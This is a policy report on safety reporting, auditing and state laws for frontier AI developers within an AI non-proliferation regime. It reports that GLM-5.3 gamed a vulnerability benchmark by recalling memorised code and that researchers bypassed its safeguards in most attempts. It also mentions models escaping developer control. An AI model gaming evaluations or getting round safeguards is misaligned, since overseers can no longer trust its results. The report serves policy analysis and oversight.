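# Safety reporting and independent auditing of frontier AI developers as part of an AI non-proliferation regime

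## What non-proliferation means for AI, and what reports and audits are

An AI non-proliferation regime is a set of rules, institutions and checks that states would use to try to keep the most dangerous AI capabilities from spreading. Only pieces of one exist so far, such as the export controls on advanced AI chips that the United States introduced in October 2022. The name and much of the thinking come from nuclear non-proliferation. In one part of such a regime, companies that build advanced AI report on the dangers of their models and on their own precautions, and independent auditors check those reports. Two law professors, Martin and Kelly (2026), argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that constraints on building and deploying such AI can take forms that allow verification, reporting and independent audit.

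### Models, weights and computation

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, so which models qualify changes as models improve. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a detailed proposal for outside checks on AI companies, counts a system as frontier if its performance on a broad set of general tests is no more than a year behind the best. The companies that train such models are frontier developers.

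A developer trains a model by running huge quantities of text and other data through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. The weights are stored in computer files, and anyone who copies those files has the model without having paid to train it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which treats advanced AI as a matter of national security, points out that a thief could also remove the safeguards and train the model further for harmful work. Many developers therefore keep their weights closed, so customers send requests to the company's servers and never hold the files. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

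Training takes a great deal of computation, which researchers count in arithmetic operations. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives figures of about 2 × 10²¹ operations for training OpenAI's GPT-2 and about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, ten thousand times as many. Several governments have used the amount of training computation to decide which models deserve extra scrutiny, and 10²⁶ operations became a common threshold. Such thresholds are attractive because a developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will use before it starts, while nobody may know what the model can do until it is finished, or even on sale.

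The number of operations is still only a proxy for danger. As developers learn to get more capability from each operation, a dangerous model can fall below a fixed threshold, and Belfield concedes that large gains of this kind would weaken the case for governing AI through computing power. Brundage and colleagues define the frontier by capability because it is more closely tied to harm.

### Four routes by which a capability spreads

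Proliferation means the spread of a dangerous AI capability to more actors. The capability might be expert help in making a pathogen or skill at breaking into a power grid's control systems. It can reach a new actor by theft, open release, imitation or independent development.

Theft means copying the weights without permission. Hendrycks and colleagues worry as much about insiders as about outside hackers, including employees who believe that everyone should have the technology. They also describe a researcher who visits their home country and cannot leave until officials have extracted the company's secrets. Belfield applied a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research organisation, and reported in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third level, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs or a disloyal employee.

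In an open release, the developer publishes the model's weights. This is usually legal and very useful to scientists, but nobody can take the files back. Hendrycks and colleagues think that publishing a model able to help with weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than losing it to a rival superpower, because terrorists could have it too. They want an international ban on releasing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a more graduated rule that would let developers share more or less of a model depending on demonstrated safety and the risks of the setting.

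A developer can imitate another company's model without stealing its weights. In a process called distillation, it opens accounts with the company, sends the model a very large number of questions, and trains its own model on the answers. The resulting model may not match the original, but the imitator saves much of the cost of the original research. The company being imitated has to detect distillation in its own customers' traffic.

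That leaves independent development, in which another company or state trains a comparable model from scratch. Expensive chips slow this down, and in 2024 Belfield expected that regulators would need to watch only five to ten large companies. He also named two ways around chip controls: training methods that need less computation, and a domestic chip industry. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* treats the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a warning. It concludes that an approach copied from nuclear safeguards is no longer enough, because once a strong model is cheap to train and runs on local hardware, outsiders can neither monitor how people use it nor enforce its guardrails.

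A regime can ask a developer that already has a dangerous model how it guards against theft, what it plans to publish and whether it watches for imitators, but a new developer in an uncooperative country files no reports.

### The nuclear bargain and its AI counterpart

The nuclear regime rests on a bargain set out in the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 promise not to help others get the bomb, and the remaining members promise not to acquire one. In return, all of them keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy and undertake to negotiate on disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which counts 191 states in the treaty, checks compliance. States declare what they hold, and inspectors compare the declarations with the records and stocks at each facility. Export controls reinforce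 these checks, since no member may supply nuclear material to a state without nuclear weapons unless that material comes under safeguards, the agency's system of accounting and inspection. The IAEA describes safeguards as, among other things, the "trigger" for other responses by the international community. The system depends on states' consent. For example, inspectors have not seen three Iranian sites since American and Israeli forces struck them in June 2025, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed*.

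In a non-proliferation regime for AI, advanced chips would take the place of uranium. Both are scarce and very hard to make, and few actors have enough of either. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) accepts this comparison but argues that the important similarities end there, because states can tell a civil nuclear programme from a military one but cannot draw the same distinction for AI. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), who work in arms control, argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that treaties work on capabilities that states can define, limit and monitor, while the main effects of AI may come through the systems it changes, which nobody can count.

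A nuclear inspector can weigh plutonium, but an outsider who wants to know what an AI model can do, and how well its developer guards it, depends heavily on that developer, which has the model, the test results and the staff. Developers' reports would therefore play the role of a state's nuclear declarations, and audits would play much of the role of inspections. Chip controls would remain the physical part of the regime.

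### Two meanings of AI non-proliferation

People who apply the nuclear term "non-proliferation" to AI have different goals. Hendrycks and colleagues use it to mean keeping dangerous AI away from rogue actors, which they define as terrorist groups and small pariah states. They propose tracking chips to prevent smuggling, protecting model weights, and building safeguards into models while screening customers who want fewer restrictions. They do not try to keep AI from China. They think security tight enough to stop a superpower's spies is implausible, partly because Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most American AI companies. For rivalry between great powers, they rely on deterrence, in which each side threatens to sabotage a project that endangers it.

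On this understanding, the US and Chinese governments have a common interest in non-proliferation, much as both want to keep plutonium from terrorists. Brookings has published essays by American and Chinese participants in a joint dialogue on whether the two governments could coordinate against misuse of AI by non-state actors.

Belfield's "NPT for AI" would limit which states and firms may build frontier models. An International AI Agency would set standards and monitor compliance. Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. A government could also deny these chips to a domestic company that declined oversight. Belfield and co-authors estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips would be affected. Belfield admits that excluded countries might resent the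 plan, as they have resented the NPT, for dividing the world into those who may have a dangerous capability and those who may not. He also thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China.

What a developer and its auditor must do depends on which of the two aims the regime pursues. If the aim is to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, the auditor needs to know whether the weights are secure, whether the model refuses to help make a pathogen, and whether the company knows its customers. If the aim is to control who builds frontier AI, someone must also establish who is training what, and on which chips, well enough to convince foreign governments. The proposals also differ on whether developers should need a regulator's permission. Belfield would eventually have regulators approve risky training runs in advance. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer mandatory government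 tests of safeguards, backed by legal liability, because good practice can change every year and most agencies lack the expertise to license it.

Some specialists reject the non-proliferation framing. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, is open to the individual measures that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, but thinks that stopping the spread of misusable models is the wrong goal beyond a couple of years. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that the nuclear comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Both objections weigh more against the goal of a lasting barrier than against reports and audits, because a government that expected every capability to spread within two years would still want advance notice of those capabilities.

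### From a claim to an action

Reports and audits work in four steps. A developer makes a claim, it supports the claim with evidence, an outsider checks the evidence, and an authority acts on the result.

Suppose a company's safety framework, its published plan for reducing catastrophic risk, promises a certain standard of cybersecurity once its models reach a given level of ability. The company then announces such a model and claims to meet the standard. Its evidence might be a list of everyone who can access the weights, logs of who did, and the results of attempted break-ins by specialists it hired. An auditor reviews this evidence, interviews staff and perhaps attempts its own break-in. Belfield gives this kind of comparison between promised and actual security as one of the less intrusive checks that an international agency could begin with. If the company falls short of the standard,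 a regulator might order fixes or delay the release.

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditing does not replace regulation, and that it needs meaningful standards to audit against and strong incentives to comply with them. These incentives can come from insurers, investors or government purchasers as well as from a regulator. A draft law that the AI developer Anthropic has proposed to American legislators combines reporting, auditing and enforcement. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, developers would have to test their models, publish the findings and let independent evaluators review the models routinely. The government could then block a release that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage.

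### Who reads a report

A developer can report to the public or to government. A public report commits the company in front of customers, researchers, journalists and competitors, and lets them compare its promises with its behaviour. It also has to leave some information out. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already withhold details of how someone might misuse a model to make chemical or biological weapons, since those details could help someone do it. They expect public information to become less adequate over time, partly because companies may keep some dangerous models for internal use only.

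A confidential report to government can contain details that the public version omits, such as the date of a planned training run, the weak points in a company's security or the location of a large data centre. But citizens then have to trust officials to read the report, understand it and act on it.

Auditing is a compromise between the two, because auditors see the confidential material and publish a conclusion that others can use. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the public a summary or redacted version of the audit report and sending the full text to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators.

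### What makes something an audit

A test of a model, which researchers usually call an evaluation, measures what the model does. An evaluator might give it a hundred virology problems and count the correct answers. The score describes only that version of the model under the conditions of that test.

An audit covers the organisation as well as the model. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. Their definition of a frontier AI audit also requires an independent third party with deep and secure access to non-public information. The auditor may rerun the virology test, and may also ask whether the company tested the version it released, who saw the results, and who had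 the power to stop the launch. Evaluations of a released product leave out much of this, and they don't cover models that a company uses only internally.

An inspection is a visit to a site to check what is there. Nuclear inspectors attach seals, take samples and measure material, and they may also audit the books, so inspections and audits overlap. A data-centre inspector could check that no one had tampered with the chips, but would not learn from this how the company decides whether to release a model.

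Certification is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a standard. It usually follows an audit, and a government can attach a permission to it. Belfield, for example, proposes making a country's access to advanced chips depend on certification of its AI rules. A bridge or boiler changes little after it is examined, but developers adjust their models and the surrounding software all the time, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when a key one no longer holds.

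## The argument that reports and audits limit the spread of dangerous AI

An audit cannot stop anyone from copying a file or training a model. The case for putting reports and audits into a non-proliferation regime is indirect, and it has five premises:

1. Dangerous capabilities appear first at a few developers.
2. Governments cannot control a capability that they do not know exists.
3. Developers' own accounts of their models and precautions are not reliable enough to act on.
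4. Outsiders can check those accounts.
5. A failed check leads to better security, or to restraint over what the developer releases.

If all five claims are true, requiring developers to report and letting outsiders audit them will slow the spread of dangerous AI. The evidence is much better for some claims than for others.

### How well the premises hold

The best evidence that dangerous capabilities start with a few developers comes from computer hacking, which governments test closely. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. For their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they gave it 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs code inside the Chrome browser and asked it to turn each one into a working attack. The most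 capable models ran code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so for none.

The number of developers able to train a model of a given capability grows as costs fall, however. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, cite an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024 some 29 organisations had trained models with more computation than GPT-3. Toner raises the possibility that a new technique could also make models that are already public much better at hacking. The capability would then appear in many places at once, and no developer would have had anything to report beforehand.

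The premise about government ignorance is too strong. Officials can restrict chips without knowing what any model can do, and they can test any model on sale. UK AISI and CAISI published their findings on Kimi K3 a week after its launch and four days before Moonshot's own deadline for publishing the weights. Ignorance is a real obstacle when it concerns a company's internal models, planned training runs and security, which outsiders can't examine by buying or downloading a model. Knowing what a model can do is also not enough to control it. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights even after the two institutes found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations.

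A developer's account of its own model can be accurate but selective, because the developer chooses which benchmark to advertise. In August 2026 another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), announced a model named GLM-5.3 and said it had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). The research group Epoch AI combines results into a broader index of hacking ability. On that index, GLM-5.3 scored only as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, as Lee and Barry found in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (2026).

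In that case, though, the company was boasting. A company that understates a danger or overstates its security poses a greater risk to a non-proliferation regime, and here the argument rests more on incentives than on proven false reports. A company that could lose a product launch over a bad result has an obvious reason to present the result well.

How much outsiders can establish depends on what they get to see, and test scores alone can mislead them. The security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. The model drew on remembered code in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Counting only correct answers would have overstated the skill the model had shown at finding new flaws. Irregular discovered the problem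 by reviewing transcripts of the runs.

The last premise, that a failed check changes what the developer does, holds only if some authority can require the change. Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was very good at exploiting security flaws and held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). After the release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but Irregular had a similar result, with the model refusing none of its 13 attack scenarios. Z.ai chose the length of its own pause, and the premise would hold only if someone else could have required a longer one.

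### Which routes the argument reaches

The argument is strongest when the danger is theft of a model's weights. The developer holds the weights, an auditor can test how well they are protected, and the developer can fix any weaknesses itself. All the argument's premises apply in this case, and success clearly means that the weights are not stolen.

Nobody can recall published weights, so an audit can help contain an open model only if it happens before release. Someone must also report the capability and have the power to order a delay before then. The American government does not appear to do this even at home. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the government's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but leaves out open ones.

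Audits probably add less protection against imitation. An auditor can check whether a company watches for distillation, but the company already has a commercial motive to do so. The model at risk is also on public sale, so nobody needs a report to learn that it exists. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

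The argument has almost no force when a firm outside the regime develops dangerous AI independently, because that firm files no reports. Reports from the leading developers then help only to forecast what others will probably be able to build before long.

### Toner's objection: capabilities become cheap

Toner agrees that AI could help terrorists carry out catastrophic attacks and that society is not ready for this, but disagrees about the remedy. A policy can target the frontier, meaning the most advanced systems at the time, or a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox. Misuse is a problem of fixed capabilities, and the cost of matching any given level of performance falls steeply once somebody has reached it, even though the cost of building the best model in the world keeps rising.

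Toner illustrates the point with uranium. Suppose the amount needed for a bomb kept shrinking until the traces in the soil of a large plot of land were enough. Inspectors would have to watch more and more people, and inspections would work less and less well.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared an open-weight DeepSeek model with a closed Anthropic model that had come out five months earlier and performed about as well on short hacking tasks. On tasks that both solved every time, the Anthropic model cost $12.50 per task and the DeepSeek model cost $0.28. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of the group's research, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier's performance within a year or less.

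Toner would therefore treat the gap between the frontier and wide availability as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Modest delays in the spread of a capability lengthen the buffer, as do better forecasts of which capabilities are coming. Toner supports both, and praises AI companies for running trials that measure how much their models help people make biological weapons. How much reports and audits can contribute depends on the length of the buffer.

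### How far open-weight models lag

To estimate the lag, researchers usually take an open-weight model's score and find when a closed model first reached it. The estimate varies with the test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), used an index of general ability, as did *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026). CAISI (2026) assessed both the general and the hacking abilities of GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. Digital Watch reported CAISI's findings on DeepSeek's V4 Pro in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

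| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 2 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | General | Best models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |
| Digital Watch | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
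| Lee and Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The shortest estimates of how far open models lag probably understate the gap. An analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, put the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. One likely reason for the difference is that public questions end up in training data. There is a smaller error in the other direction, since UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models by not tuning them for its tests.

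Estimates of the lag show no clear trend. The British institute's estimate for hacking fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026, while Epoch AI's average for general ability rose from about 3 months in October 2025 to 4 months in May 2026. The lag may now grow because American officials have tightened the rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies and closed developers are making their models harder to copy. Tom's Hardware reports that the two together could stretch it to 9 months, but this is only a forecast.

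Open-weight models seem to match a public closed model two to eight months after its release, or four to seven months for hacking skills. This limits what audits can achieve. A thief who copies the weights on launch day gets capabilities that would otherwise arrive with the next good open model. Perfect security therefore delays access to those capabilities by about the length of the lag, plus any time the developer kept the model to itself before launch.

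Whether the regime can limit the spread of dangerous open-weight models depends on who belongs to it. On 3 December 2026, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's measure. If American regulators had blocked Ergo, the best open model in the world would have been no less capable.

Reports can give defenders more warning even when they don't delay the spread of dangerous AI. These lags all start from the day a closed model goes on sale, but Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed Anthropic model 64 days after that model went on sale. If Anthropic had been using the model internally for two months before the sale, a report at the start of internal use would have given defenders about four months' notice instead of two.

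### What a few months are worth

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks on software by itself. The company gave access only to selected defenders. They used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues, who judged that models with similar abilities had become available to attackers about five months later. The figures are Anthropic's own, but this is the clearest example of a short delay doing some good. Anthropic restricted the model by its own choice, so the example is not evidence that audits produce such delays.

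After finding a flaw, defenders also have to fix it and get users to install the update. Open-source developers often publish a fix before most users have installed it, and an attacker can study the fix to work out the flaw. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, showed that GLM-5.3 could do this for six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders who spend the whole buffer finding flaws and leave the updates for later may waste much of it.

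The value of a few months' delay is less certain for biological weapons. UK AISI warns against assuming that the lags in hacking ability also apply to biology. The defences also take longer to build. Toner's suggestions include stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring and vaccines that work against many pathogens, and half a year would barely be enough to start most of these. Screening orders for synthetic DNA might be quicker. An early report is therefore more useful here than a short delay, because it lets a health ministry start on these defences well before any model on sale has the capability.

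### The missing bottleneck

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a different objection in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Nuclear non-proliferation was enormously costly, they write, but states could enforce it because there is no easy way to build a bomb without enriched uranium. They argue that AI has no such physical bottleneck, since the core techniques are widely known and rival states can match the frontier within months. A government determined to stop the spread would have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to closed ones, and then perhaps the movement of researchers. A technical breakthrough that made training cheap could undo all of these restrictions. *You Can't Export-Control the Future*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, similarly argues that AI is starting to look "less like uranium and more like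 malware".

Hendrycks and colleagues see advanced chips as a bottleneck. They cite a correlation of more than 95% between the computation that goes into a model and its performance on standard tests. Whether chips can be counted the way uranium is matters mainly for agreements between states. Toner's distinction settles part of the dispute. Chip controls can plausibly limit who assembles the hundreds of thousands of chips in a frontier data centre, but they can't stop someone with eight chips in a basement. Chips are therefore a bottleneck for the newest capabilities, but less of one as each capability gets cheaper.

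The objection about the burdens of non-proliferation applies much more strongly to some measures than to others. Kapoor and Narayanan call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms that have not yet happened, burdens people who did not cause them, and bypasses normal lawmaking. An emergency order blocking a release would do all three. Voluntary evaluations before release rank low on this scale, and Kapoor and Narayanan think they could give defenders more time if done well. They also list transparency and auditing among the measures that people on both sides of the debate support.

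Some writers worry about a slippery slope, and ask anyone who favours extraordinary measures to state where they would stop. The worry applies to audits too, because a report that reveals a dangerous capability creates pressure to restrict it. A regime could require only reports, audits and security for a developer's own weights. This would restrict liberty little, because it would not limit other people's research or open models, but it would also give up any attempt to control open release.

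### The same information serves adaptation

The alternative to denying access to dangerous AI is to make society harder to hurt, which also requires information. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle of identifying a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and measuring whether it worked. Early information gives people more time to do this. Bernardi and colleagues want information about large training runs before they begin, dangerous capabilities before release, customers' use of a model after release, and incidents when they occur. They recommend that frontier companies report their development plans and risks, and that outside assessments inform the most serious decisions. These measures are close to those a non-proliferation regime would include.

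Even a proposal designed to replace safeguards-style verification would still depend on it. The Arms Control Association article suggests taxing AI products in proportion to how much they could contribute to weapons of mass destruction, with credits for companies that help to reduce the danger. Someone would have to rate each product, and the ratings would need to be audited because companies would have an incentive to argue them down to reduce their tax.

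The overlap is only partial, because containment and adaptation need different readers. For containment, it can be enough for a regulator to know in confidence how a company guards its weights. Adaptation requires the warning to reach the people who run hospitals, power grids and small government offices, which Kapoor and Narayanan name among the systems with the weakest defences. Those people need to know what kind of attack to expect and roughly when, but not where the weights are stored. In June 2026 the leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Preparations were slow, partly because the industry could not agree on how to measure the risk, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Audited reports that used common measures would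 help with that, provided officials passed on the warning in time for people to act on it.

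## What developers must report about their models and safeguards

Many frontier developers published accounts of their safety precautions before any law required them to. California's legislature found in 2025 that not all of these accounts were consistent or sufficient, and made reporting mandatory. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the European Union has its own rules. A bill in Congress would replace the state laws with a federal one.

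### The laws and whom they cover

California's governor signed *SB 53*, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives the act's effective date as 1 January 2026. The act defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer counts as "large", and has much heavier duties, if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Confidential reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

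New York's governor signed a first version of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended act repeats most of California's definitions and duties, and sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can add reporting requirements by regulation.

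Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, becoming the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and companies must register from that day, but they do not have to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor until 1 January 2028.

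The federal *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, introduced by Representative Jay Obernolte, is still a bill. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write detailed rules and receive reports. It would also bar states from setting their own requirements for frontier AI transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Trahan's office lists all three state laws as targets of that ban.

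The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories must maintain a safety and security framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office (Zhu 2026, *Silent Revision*).

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Models covered | Who must publish or maintain a framework |
|---|---|---|---|
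| SB 53 (California) | In force | Over 10²⁶ operations | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million a year |
| RAISE Act (New York) | In force from 1 January 2027 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Same as California |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | In force from 1 January 2027, in stages | Over 10²⁶ operations | Same as California, from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Bill | Over 10²⁶ operations | Frontier developers with revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion in three years |
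| AI Act and Code of Practice (EU) | In application | Presumed to pose systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations | Signatories of the Code |

The American texts define catastrophic risk in the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

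The definition covers risks from a developer's "storage" of a model as well as from its use, so it includes the risk that someone steals and misuses the weights. It excludes information that anyone could get from a source other than an AI model, so a Californian developer can't dismiss a danger by pointing out that an open-weight model already gives the same help. The federal bill is less clear, because it counts only weapons assistance "that is not publicly available", and a developer could argue that help from a free model is public.

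### The safety framework

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must address, and the New York and Illinois laws repeat the list almost word for word. Three of the subjects directly concern the spread of dangerous capabilities.

The most important requirement concerns the security of model weights. A developer must describe how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties", which includes its own employees. "Unreleased" probably also covers a model that customers can use through the company's servers, since the weights stay private. The federal bill uses the term "nonpublic" instead, which clearly covers such a model.

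A framework must also set out capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the company believes a model could pose a catastrophic risk. One threshold might be the ability to help a novice do the laboratory work of a trained virologist. Thresholds matter for non-proliferation because they determine which models need strong protection. But each developer defines its own, so a model that crosses one company's threshold may not cross another's.

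Third, the developer must explain how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. Under these laws, deploying a model includes making it available for others to copy or modify, so publishing the weights counts. The state laws set no separate test for open release, even though it is irreversible. The FRONTIER Act goes a little further and lists the release of weights as an example of a substantial modification, so a company that had been selling access to a closed model would have to assess and report on it again before publishing the weights.

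The other subjects are safeguards, technical standards, outside assessors, updates to the framework, incident response, internal governance and the risks of internal use. None of the ten mentions distillation. A developer could describe its defences against distillation under safeguards or leave them out.

The state laws require a developer to describe its approach and follow it, but they don't set a standard for how good the approach must be. A company could promise that only staff with a business need may access the model weights, give that permission to half its engineers, and still comply. The public can hold the company to its promise but has little assurance that the promise is strong enough. Under the federal bill, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks.

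### The report on each model

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of an existing one. The report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use, along with a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their framework.

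A developer can put all this in its system card, the technical document that companies already publish with a new model. Illinois requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable, which should make reports easier to compare, although it does not resolve differences between companies' thresholds.

For non-proliferation, the useful part of the report is the assessment results, which show that a given capability now exists. The report need not state how much computation the developer used, or how capable the model could become if a customer trained it further. SB 53 also requires no report on a model that a company gives to outsiders mainly for evaluation, and no published report on a model that the company never releases.

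The FRONTIER Act would let a company delay publishing its report when it deploys a model confidentially for security reasons, as long as the Under Secretary receives the report by the time deployment begins. This exception would suit a release like Anthropic's restricted launch of Claude Mythos Preview to software defenders, if a company wanted to keep such a release confidential.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

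Companies often use their strongest models internally before selling them, and staff or thieves can misuse those models in the meantime. All three state laws therefore require large developers to send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state, while New York, Illinois and the federal bill require officials' agreement. The state laws exempt these summaries from public-records requests.

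These summaries could give defenders the early warning they need, but the quarterly schedule may shorten that warning considerably. A company that starts using a powerful model internally the day after it files a summary can wait almost three months to report it. Open-weight models have matched some closed models about two months after the closed models went on sale. If the company starts selling its model after a month of internal use, a comparable open-weight model could appear at about the time the next summary is due.

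The laws also do not say what a summary must contain. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, try to fill this gap with a list of questions about a model's capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. Two are especially relevant to proliferation: whether the internal model is far ahead of the public ones in a dangerous field such as hacking, and who has access to it, including roughly how many employees and how senior they are. The list also covers how long the model works without human direction and what share of the changes to the company's training software a human expert reviews.

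They suggest that companies report benchmark scores after each major update to an internal model, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. This would fix much of the problem with the quarterly schedule. They expect the extra work to be modest because developers already run the same tests before a public release.

Some companies publish more than they have to. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work inside the company in August, and that its Claude models led 26% of model research and development, up from none in February, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. These figures help outsiders judge how fast the next model may arrive, but not what a terrorist could do with it or how well the company guards it.

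According to Charnock and colleagues, the EU's Code requires the report on each model to describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including in building and testing other models. Like the American laws, the Code leaves the details open.

### Registration and ownership

From January 2027, a large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois only if it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement must give the company's name, addresses and contact people. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did so in the previous five years. Companies must renew the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, or sooner if the details change. SB 53 has no such requirement, but the FRONTIER Act would introduce one nationally.

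Ownership matters because a large shareholder may be able to influence who sees a company's models and research. Under the RAISE Act, a private developer would have to disclose that a foreign state fund held 8% of it. If the developer went public, it would no longer have to name the fund, because public companies need to name only owners of 50% or more. That threshold is too high to reveal most kinds of influence.

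The statements these laws require also cover far less than nuclear declarations do. A registered developer does not have to list its data centres, chips, models or planned training runs. A regime to control who builds frontier AI would need such a list.

### A specimen report

Suppose that an imaginary company, Marlow AI, releases a model called Marlow 3 in March 2027. Marlow is privately owned, had revenue of $2 billion last year, operates in California and New York, and used 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train the model. Its filings might look like this:

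| Subject | Published | Redacted | Sent to state officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | A model is high-risk in biology if it lets novices match trained biologists on a set of laboratory tasks | The list of tasks | Nothing further |
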